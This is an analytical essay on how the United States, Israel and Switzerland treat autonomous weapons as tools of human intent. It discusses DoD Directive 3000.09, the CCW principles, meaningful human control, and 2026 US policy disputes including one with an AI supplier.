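# Weapons as instruments of human intent: the United States, Israel and Switzerland on human control of autonomous weapons

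## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the idea of a weapon as a tool

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or to strike radars and warships. Governments have argued since 2013 about whether the law of war needs new rules for them, and much of the argument is about what people must know, decide and supervise when a machine picks the object it strikes. Some governments describe an autonomous weapon as a tool that, like a rifle, carries out what its users mean to do. In their view, what matters is therefore whether it does so reliably and whether those users meant something lawful. The United States has stated this idea most fully. Israel and Switzerland also reason from what people judge or intend, but they do not always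 reach the same conclusions.

A soldier with a rifle sees a person, concludes that the person is an enemy fighter, aims and pulls the trigger. A pilot with a homing missile also chooses the target, one enemy aircraft, but once the missile's seeker has locked on, the missile steers itself to follow the aircraft. A commander might instead send a small armed drone to circle over a valley for an hour and dive on any tank that its sensors detect. The commander has then chosen the place, the period and the type of target, but whether the drone strikes, which tank it hits and when all depend on what drives through the valley.

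Specialists describe the difference by splitting an attack into its critical functions. Identifying means recognising an object as one of a certain kind, such as a tank. Selecting means choosing one such object as the target, and engaging means applying force to it. A person does all of this with the rifle, while the drone does it after launch by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, the pattern of readings that makes the weapon treat an object as a target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, gives as examples the shape, the infrared or radar signature, and the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to fit the ICRC's definition, which includes a land mine set off by a certain weight. The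 definition excludes decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets to people but does not itself fire.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) points out that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The homing missile shows why the boundary matters. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper for talks in Geneva, the United States called homing missiles "relatively rudimentary autonomous weapons" that armed forces have used for many years. The ICRC leaves out weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined. Each side has, in effect, chosen a precedent. If the precedent is the homing missile, autonomy is an old feature that improved accuracy and needed no treaty. The land mine is a worse precedent, because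 armed forces used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons and caused severe harm to civilians. States first restricted anti-personnel mines and later adopted a treaty banning them.

### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), which the United States usually calls the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It does not mention autonomous weapons, so the general rules on attacks apply to them. Most of the dispute is about three of those rules.

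The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a farmhouse has to become one, for example when enemy troops fire from it, and it may stop being one before a drone sent to attack it arrives. For this reason the ICRC thinks that commanders can more safely use target profiles against missiles, radars and warships, and that using them against people is difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the rule.

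Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the incidental harm to civilians and their property to be excessive relative to the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. An attack on the tank in the valley may be lawful while the tank stands alone but unlawful once it parks beside a crowded market. A profile based only on the tank's shape and heat contains no information about the market.

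The duty to take precautions in attack requires feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians, such as a warning before the attack. In its 2017 paper, the United States adds measures suited to autonomous weapons. Operators might monitor the system and stop it if it malfunctions or circumstances change, and engineers might build in mechanisms that lower the risk of civilian casualties. The commander in the example could limit the drone to less than an hour, shrink the search area or keep a radio link to call it back.

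An autonomous weapon mainly changes when people can make these judgements. The soldier with the rifle can make them in the second before firing, but the commander of the drone has to make most of them before launch, about a situation that does not yet exist. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it remains active. That conclusion depends on an unsettled point of law. IHL attaches most of these duties to an "attack", and lawyers disagree about whether the drone's whole flight is one attack or each strike is a separate one, and about whether the attack begins at launch or when the sensors find a tank. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that began at activation, since no human decision comes between activation and the strike. On a different reading, the commander might have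 less to assess at launch, but someone would then have to explain who makes the legal assessment afterwards.

### The Geneva talks and the 2019 principles

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that now has 128 parties. The convention is a framework whose protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). After three years of informal expert meetings, the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, which has met since 2017 to discuss what diplomats in Geneva call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Both the parties and the group decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Under the consensus rule, opposition from major military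 powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the parties from opening treaty negotiations in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The parties gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

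A text that emerges from such talks contains wording that no government was prepared to block. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group replaced with an agreed version in September 2026, characterizes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It adds that a system still counts if a human operator set the parameters of the target. The drone over the valley is therefore autonomous under the draft even though the commander told it to look for tanks. The idea of a weapon as a tool depends on how much the commander's instruction settles, which is a separate question.

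The group's most quoted product is a set of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019 and printed in the *Final report* (2019) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems. They restate a state's duty of legal review, which is to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, and they place the use of any weapon within a responsible chain of human command. The most relevant here is principle (b), which states that "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that this applies to the weapon's entire life cycle, from research and design through testing to use. Principle (i) says that policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology.

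In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 found principle (b) useful because even opponents of autonomous weapons mistakenly say that such weapons will be unable to apply the rules on proportionality. Those rules bind people, and no machine has ever had to apply them. Moyes also saw a problem that the principle does not address. A military institution can authorise a system with so much scope for action that the commander is formally accountable for outcomes without being reasonably responsible for them. Principle (c), on the interaction between humans and machines, does not settle this either, because the "operational context" that states are to consider could mean one particular mission or merely the fact that a ship is at sea.

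### Three claims inside the tool idea

Calling an autonomous weapon a tool involves several claims, and one can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

The descriptive claim is that the machine has no intentions of its own, and few participants in the Geneva talks would deny it. The ICRC, which wants far stricter rules than the United States does, observes that some proponents of these weapons speak of the system making a "decision", and replies that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. But the machine's lack of intentions does not show that any person wanted the outcome. A land mine has no intentions either, and the soldier who buried it may be far away when a farmer steps on it years later.

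The legal claim is that the duties of international humanitarian law (IHL) fall on people. In its 2017 paper, the United States argued that people must make sure they use a weapon in a discriminate and proportionate way, and that the law does not require the weapon itself to determine whether its target is a military objective or whether an attack would be proportionate. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems made the same point in its 2025 draft, which says that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

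The United States and the ICRC agree on that sentence but disagree about what it implies. The United States argues that a weapon's inability to reason about law is no reason to forbid it, since nobody expects a missile to do so. The ICRC is concerned that the people who must do the reasoning will probably not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. It therefore wants tight limits on targets, duration and area. Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute trace the split to two readings of IHL. On one reading, the law regulates effects, and an armed force may combine humans and machines however it likes so long as the effects are lawful. On the other, the law also requires human beings to make certain evaluations themselves. They found no general answer in existing law about how much human involvement it requires, so the legal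 claim alone cannot settle the disagreement.

The third claim is that a weapon is acceptable to the extent that its effects match what its users intended. It comes closest to the American position. The United States wrote in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that the key issue is "ensuring that machines help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. The argument is that commanders intend to obey the law and spare civilians, so a weapon that does what they intend helps them to do both. This standard is not enough on its own, because a weapon that hits a hospital its operator aimed at also does what the operator intended. The United States accepts this. Its 2017 paper states that people who use autonomous weapons to target civilians may be held responsible, and it rules out disproportionate attacks with any weapon.

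A harder problem is how precise the intention has to be. The commander in the valley meant to destroy tanks, without having any particular tank in mind. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes the relevant intent as being to strike "a specific target or target group". The enemy tanks in the valley are a target group, so a drone that hits any of them has done what the commander meant. If the commander had to intend to hit a particular object, hardly any weapon that searches an area could meet the standard. But the more broadly a commander describes the target, the harder it becomes for the weapon to do anything unintended. A drone ordered to hit every warm vehicle in the valley would almost never act against its user's intention. Protecting civilians would then depend on the rules of distinction and proportionality, and the intent standard would add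 little. Supporters of the rival standard, meaningful human control, make the stronger demand that humans have enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force.

The United States, Israel and Switzerland agree on much of the descriptive claim and the legal claim. All three took part in the 2019 meeting that endorsed the guiding principles, and any of them could have blocked the text under the consensus rule. They differ over the intent standard and what law should follow from it. The United States treats the match between intention and effect as a goal for engineers, trainers and commanders, and argued in 2018 that new international standards would be impractical because technology might soon make them obsolete. Israel emphasises human judgement throughout the weapon's life. It wrote in a 2024 submission to the United Nations that such weapons "may serve both military necessity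 and humanitarian considerations". The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed Israel and the United States among the states opposed to a treaty or undecided about one. Switzerland uses human intent as a test of which weapons states should prohibit, and was a lead sponsor of the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons (Switzerland 2024).

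## The United States: weapons that carry out the commander's intent

American doctrine on autonomous weapons consists largely of the Pentagon's instructions to its own engineers, trainers and commanders. The central text is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in November 2012. A May 2017 edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) updated only titles and references. The first substantial revision, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

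According to the Department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Department kept the core of the policy in the 2023 revision and changed the text because the technology, its own structure and the security environment had changed.

The United States explained the policy to other governments in its working papers of 2017 and 2018. In the 2018 paper, it named two ways to make sure that a weapon carries out its commander's intention: reducing the risk of "unintended engagements" and letting people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both phrases come from the Directive, and neither rules out any type of weapon.

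Many people have misunderstood the Directive. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote it recalled that advocacy groups seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots in the Pentagon's basement, while many people inside the building believed that the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. Writers for Lawfare described the same misunderstanding and explained that the Directive only sets out when a weapon needs an extra level of scrutiny. In 2018, the United States told the Geneva talks that the policy reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes targeting "decisions".

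### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even when an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is a class of targets, so it does not qualify. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if a commander locates a tank column and sends the drone after it. The same drone with the same software is autonomous if it circles over a valley and dives on any tank it detects, as in the earlier example. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting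 and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

This makes the categories hard to apply to hardware. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* calls them imprecise because many existing weapons fit several definitions, depending on their operating mode. The American documents are not fully consistent either. The United States called "fire and forget" homing missiles autonomous in its 2017 paper, but the Directive classifies them as semi-autonomous as long as crews follow tactics that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected.

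The Directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions or unarmed vehicles. By excluding mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, the Department avoids applying its doctrine to the case in which the user's intention has least to do with who gets hurt.

### When an attack on the right target is unintended

The 2012 wording defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects that human operators did not intend as targets of US military operations. This includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may use force) and the commander's intent. The 2023 wording is similar, but it refers to the intentions of "commanders or operators" and to force "against" people or objects instead of force that damages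 them.

The definition covers striking the wrong target, as well as striking the right one but causing too much harm around it. If a commander orders a strike on the condition that no civilians are hurt, and one dies, the engagement is unintended, although the law of war might have allowed that death. If the commander instead expects some civilian deaths, and the law, the rules of engagement and the orders all allow for them, the Department would not call the strike unintended, even though nobody wanted those people to die.

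An unintended engagement also need not be a crime. The United States wrote in its 2017 paper that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war, even when they kill civilians. It added that investigators should judge a commander on the information available at the time and consider whether the commander acted in good faith. The term is therefore useful mainly to engineers and trainers, who can treat a drone's mistake as a problem to fix whether or not anyone has broken the law.

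One example in the 2018 paper is an attack that goes exactly as ordered. Suppose a commander authorises the drone at 9:00 to hunt enemy tanks over the valley for one hour. At 9:20 the two sides agree to a ceasefire. At 9:40 the drone finds an enemy tank inside the search area and destroys it. The United States argued that such an attack could be unintended, even though the drone worked properly and the commander had authorised the target, because the facts had changed significantly between the authorisation and the engagement.

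On this view, a commander's intent includes the circumstances the commander took for granted as well as the wording of the order. In this case, the commander assumed that the war was still going on. That partly answers the worry that a commander can make almost any strike an intended one by describing the target broadly enough. Although the drone's target is "any tank in the valley", a strike on such a tank can defeat the commander's purpose. The reasoning should also apply to other changes, such as a tank crew surrendering or a tank parking beside a crowded market. But the United States offered no test for deciding which changes are significant enough.

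The Directive's remedy is to limit the engagement. Under the 2012 text, a weapon had to complete an engagement within a timeframe consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it could not, it had to stop or request more input from an operator. In 2023 the Department added a geographic limit and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

A drone needs only a clock and a satellite receiver to stay within limits of time and area, but it has no sensor that can detect a ceasefire. The operator can recall it at 9:20 if the radio link holds. If the enemy is jamming the link, the only protection left is the timer, which still has 40 minutes to run. A ten-minute limit would have prevented the strike, but the commander would then have needed six launches to cover the hour. The Congressional Research Service notes that the expected military value of these weapons lies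 in places where communications are poor or absent. Operators are therefore least able to recall the weapons where armed forces most want to use them. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it is in the air for a much shorter time.

### Why "appropriate" has no fixed meaning

The Directive's best-known sentence requires designers to make weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". A separate rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

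The Congressional Research Service describes this judgment as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and adds that it does not require manual control of the weapon. The United States' preference for "judgment" over "control" is part of its dispute with supporters of meaningful human control.

The 2018 paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of one weapon. A computer might perform some functions better than a person, while people should still perform others.

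Missile defence is the main example. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships, and Aegis is a naval combat system that combines radar with interceptor missiles. Both have autonomous functions that help target incoming missiles and other projectiles. The United States argued that such systems strike these targets far faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. Requiring a person to approve every shot would take time that the crew does not have. People still exercise judgment when they decide whether to switch the system on and which mode to run it in.

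The 2017 paper describes another benefit of defensive systems that intercept shells. When a base is shelled, a common response is to fire back at once at the place the shells came from. Intercepting the shells gives the commander time to consider a more deliberate and precise response. Letting a machine choose which shell to shoot down can therefore improve a human decision that puts far more people at risk.

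The United States also mentioned an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The example shows that a machine can carry out a person's intention while that person is not in control. But the intention is easy to predict in this case, because every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground. It is much less certain what a commander would want done about a tank beside a market, and no engineer could safely program the answer in advance.

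Missile defence is an easy case for autonomy in other ways too. An incoming missile resembles few other things and rarely has anyone aboard, and waiting is dangerous. The 2018 paper predicts that as autonomous functions improve, they will be more appropriate than manual control in more situations. That is plausible for tasks where people are too slow. The argument from speed is weaker for a drone that circles for an hour, because there is often time to ask somebody.

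### From design to use

The Directive's requirements are meant to ensure that a weapon carries out human intent, and they apply from design to battlefield use. An autonomous weapon without an exemption must pass a senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

In the development review, three officials must approve the project: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces. They check that the design will allow appropriate human judgment, that engagements will stay within limits of time and area, and that the way the weapon selects and engages targets "accounts for risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". How the design accounts for civilians therefore depends partly on what a future commander is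 likely to want.

Lawyers carry out a preliminary legal review at the same stage and a full one before fielding. The United States is not a party to the 1977 treaty that makes such reviews compulsory, but in its 2017 paper it called them a best practice. American lawyers reviewing a weapon generally ask whether the law forbids it in all circumstances. A weapon is "inherently indiscriminate" only if nobody could use it in accordance with distinction and proportionality under any circumstances, in particular those of its intended use. Lawyers can answer most questions about targeting only when they know the facts of a particular operation. According to the paper, autonomous weapons are a partial exception because engineers program some of their behaviour in advance, so lawyers may be able to consider its implications under the law of war during development.

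Engineers then verify that the hardware and software meet their specifications and validate that the weapon does the job its users need. The tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. An enemy who learns that the drone looks for hot engines might insulate the tanks, or leave a heated decoy next to a school. Testers also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only in complex surroundings. If engineers later change the software, they have to check that the critical safety features still work. Before the military fields the weapon, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

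The Department does not promise that such weapons will never fail. It defines failure broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under the Directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This standard is reasonable for any weapon, and it leaves the Department to decide which level is acceptable.

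Training matters because a weapon can work as designed and still surprise the person using it. In 2018 the United States wrote that studies of past accidents, including those in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, had often attributed them to operator error. The military services must therefore certify that operators have learned how a weapon works and what its limits are. They must also write and periodically review doctrine and tactics for it.

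Trained operators need an interface that they can read under pressure. It must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2018 paper concedes that AI systems often work in ways that their operators cannot see, and points to a Pentagon research project on software that can explain its reasoning. The 2023 text requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain.

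In the fielding review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the officials look for results instead of plans. Tests and exercises do not count as fielding, but sending a prototype on real operations does, so a service cannot avoid the review by calling a weapon experimental. After approval, commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, training and approval. If a substantial change to its algorithms, a new kind of target or a new environment would take the weapon beyond what the officials approved, it must go through both reviews again.

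### Weapons exempt from senior review

The Department exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review, though not from testing or from the rule on human judgment:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode of operation;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with personnel, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire only at materiel, which means equipment and not people;
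- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal and non-kinetic force to materiel.

The second exemption covers a ship's Phalanx gun supervised by a crew, but not an autonomous gun that guards the same ship by firing at people. The drone in the valley fits none of the four exemptions. The Directive requires senior review of every lethal autonomous weapon designed to select and attack people, although it does not set out a general rule about autonomous weapons and human targets.

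In cases of urgent military need, one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The separate rules on testing and design still apply, but without the review, people outside the weapon's program lose their chance to check that the service has followed them.

### Who checks the judgment

Pentagon officials decide what level of human judgment is appropriate, advised by a working group made up entirely of government employees and serving military personnel. The Directive lists what they should examine but does not define "appropriate" levels of human judgment, the standard on which approval depends. Liang (2026) makes the same complaint in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Two reviewing teams could therefore follow the policy and still reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

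The Directive binds everyone in the Department, but only as an internal order. The Department can rewrite it, and the President can tell the Department to do so. If it were withdrawn, the law of war and the separate policy on legal reviews would still apply, but many of the steps described above would lose their main basis. The United States wrote in 2017 that the law of war does not, as such, require rigorous testing, so the testing requirement rests on policy.

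Outsiders can verify very little. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to undergo senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or the Department had waived it for those that did. In either case, the Department had not used its main safeguard in about seven years. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when civil society groups asked at a January 2023 briefing whether any weapon had gone through the process, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the Department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous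 weapons.

Congress has obtained somewhat more information. Laws passed for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 require the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the Directive within 30 days, to report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver. The committees can learn from this whether the Department is using the review, although the public may not.

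Human Rights Watch called the 2023 Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, though it accepted that the text showed the Department was serious about having policies. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which examined the text with Human Rights Watch, went further and argued that the Directive could make these weapons easier to develop. The Department might accept much of that description, since the Directive sets out a procedure for approving them, but it disagrees with its critics about whether the weapons are worth having.

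In its 2018 paper, the United States replied that technology changes quickly. A weapon that would risk indiscriminate effects if built today might, with later technology, put fewer civilians at risk than the existing alternatives, and a fixed rule would then forbid the safer weapon. The United States preferred joint reviews by military, acquisition, legal and policy experts before a new type of weapon comes into use. Where no specific rule applies, it wanted officials to follow the general principles of the law of war and ask, for instance, whether military necessity justifies the technology and whether it could help to distinguish civilians from combatants. It even argued that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining.

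This is a good argument for a flexible standard, and the missile-defence case supports it. But it does much less to justify leaving the Department as almost the only judge of whether it meets that standard, because an inspector general, a court or a committee of Congress could also apply the word "appropriate" case by case. The claim that autonomy will protect civilians depends on test results and combat records, most of which the Department has not published.

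### The rewrite of 2026 and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the companies that supply artificial intelligence became involved in the question of whose intentions a weapon should carry out. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to adopt a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association, called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and a legal battle followed.

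The administration set out its side of the argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. To protect American troops, the memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that many people read the contract rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic. Freedberg (2026) wrote in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the administration wants closer collaboration with AI companies as long as they comply with the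 Pentagon's demands.

The government's position fits its doctrine that a weapon should carry out the commander's intent. A supplier that can switch the weapon off or restrict its targets can make it behave in ways the commander did not intend, much as a jammer can. The memorandum keeps responsibility with commanders and the heads of agencies, who answer for the use of AI through the chain of command. There is also a democratic argument for the government's view, because elected leaders appoint these people and voters did not choose Anthropic.

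Anthropic's refusal, though, concerned a gap in the Department's assurances. The company wanted to keep a limit on fully autonomous weapons that the Directive has never contained, since American policy permits them. A promise to use a model only lawfully also guarantees less than the Directive does, because the requirements of rigorous testing and appropriate human judgment are departmental policy rather than law. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore relies on the Department to keep a policy that, by June, the President had ordered it to rewrite.

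The same memorandum requires an update of the Directive within 90 days and a review every year, so that the Department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this is the first fixed schedule for revising the Directive. The memorandum calls for systems that are reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or tell the Department to delete it from the Directive.

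Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians, which could lead host countries to restrict American access to bases or airspace. An adversary could also provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. This objection applies the doctrine's own standard, since a weapon manipulated by an enemy would carry out the enemy's intent instead of the commander's.

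Others wanted the update to go further. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considered the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is a critical gap, and favoured updating the definitions over replacing them. CSIS proposed treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 text of the Directive does not cover software that recommends a target but is not part of a weapon, even if the operator approves whatever it recommends.

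Congress also considered putting the standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill on 10 June that would require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This requirement is stronger than a duty to design weapons that allow such judgment. The bill would also write the review process into statute, require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and make the Department keep records of target selection and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the text still does not detail what human judgment would look like. The bill's list of features supports this finding, since most of them describe what the weapon must offer its operator, not how much the operator must think. Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, proposed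 design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Liang considered it uncertain whether the committee's text would pass, because the House version gave the Pentagon more discretion. Even if it passes, the testing may be hard to carry out. The Senate bill would give a central role to the office that evaluates operational tests, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office by two-thirds.

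The Department is also building an organisation to use these weapons on a larger scale. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026) described in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* as the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it. Under the 2023 Directive, combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies an autonomous weapon beyond the exemptions without specific approval. Unless the rewrite changes that rule, it would presumably also bind the head of the new command.

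## Meaningful human control and the American case against it

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, his ministry had published a doctrine note about an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law.

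The British organisation Article 36 saw that the promise and the doctrine note were compatible if "control" meant very little. In *Killer Robots* (2013), it argued that control must mean more than setting a weapon's parameters, because nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people planning an attack would need adequate information about the target area and the likely effects, an operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those people would have to answer for the outcome. The idea soon reached the United Nations, where the special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that human beings should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

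Three years later, Article 36 (2016) expanded the list to four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand how it works;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the place of use;
- timely human judgment and action, with the possibility of stepping in later;
- accountability, both for the commander and for the people who produce and maintain the system.

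For the drone over the valley, the second element would require the commander to know which objects match the target profile, how far the warhead's blast reaches and who lives nearby. The third element exists because this knowledge goes out of date.

The group did not ask for complete control, since people already accept some uncertainty when they fire a weapon. Its rule of thumb is that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon becomes less predictable and so harder to control as its area and period of operation grow. A wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small town. Article 36 argued for limiting the period partly because the commander's intent might change after launch, as in the American example of the ceasefire.

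The two camps are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. In 2016 Article 36 described control as "a mechanism for achieving commander's 'intent'", two years before the United States built its own paper around that idea. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), Article 36 added that it did not reject the need for human judgment. It saw control as the means by which people transmit their judgment to a machine. For example, someone who correctly judges that a drone must stop cannot act on that judgment without control over the drone.

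### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Article 36 left open how much of each element is enough. After a workshop in 2019, researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC addressed the practical side of human control in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). They proposed that users should have reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and should exercise "judgement and intent" in each specific attack. They described three kinds of control that help users meet these requirements.

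Some controls limit the weapon itself: which targets it may strike, over what area, for how long and with what explosive effect. They include fail-safe mechanisms, such as one that makes a drone destroy itself or fly home when it leaves its search area. Other controls change the surroundings. A navy can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships, and an army can put up fences and warning signs around the area where its weapon will operate. The remaining controls require a person to supervise the weapon at work, with the power to veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

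A commander can often make up for a weakness in one kind of control by tightening another. If the enemy is likely to jam the drone's radio link, the commander can shorten the flight, narrow the target profile or choose a valley that civilians have left. Boulanin and colleagues thought that limits on the weapon and its surroundings might be enough, in some narrow circumstances, for weapons that attack only equipment. They did not expect such limits to be enough for weapons that attack people. A soldier can surrender at any moment, and a fence or timer would not prevent a strike on someone who had just surrendered.

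Supervision sounds like the most natural form of control, but it is hard to do well. People cannot concentrate on a screen for hours, and they perform better when they have an active part in the task. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robotic vehicles safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nh is the number of humans, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one warhead would need three people. Ten such drones would need 21, so an armed force that bought them to reduce the number of operators would lose much of that saving. The formula is only a guide, but it suggests why armed forces may not keep a promise of human supervision once they use large numbers of drones.

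A person's approval does not guarantee control either. Suppose a weapon selects a target and waits for an operator to agree. Boulanin and colleagues would call the weapon remote-controlled only if the operator deliberates about that target. If the operator rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, they regard the weapon as an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

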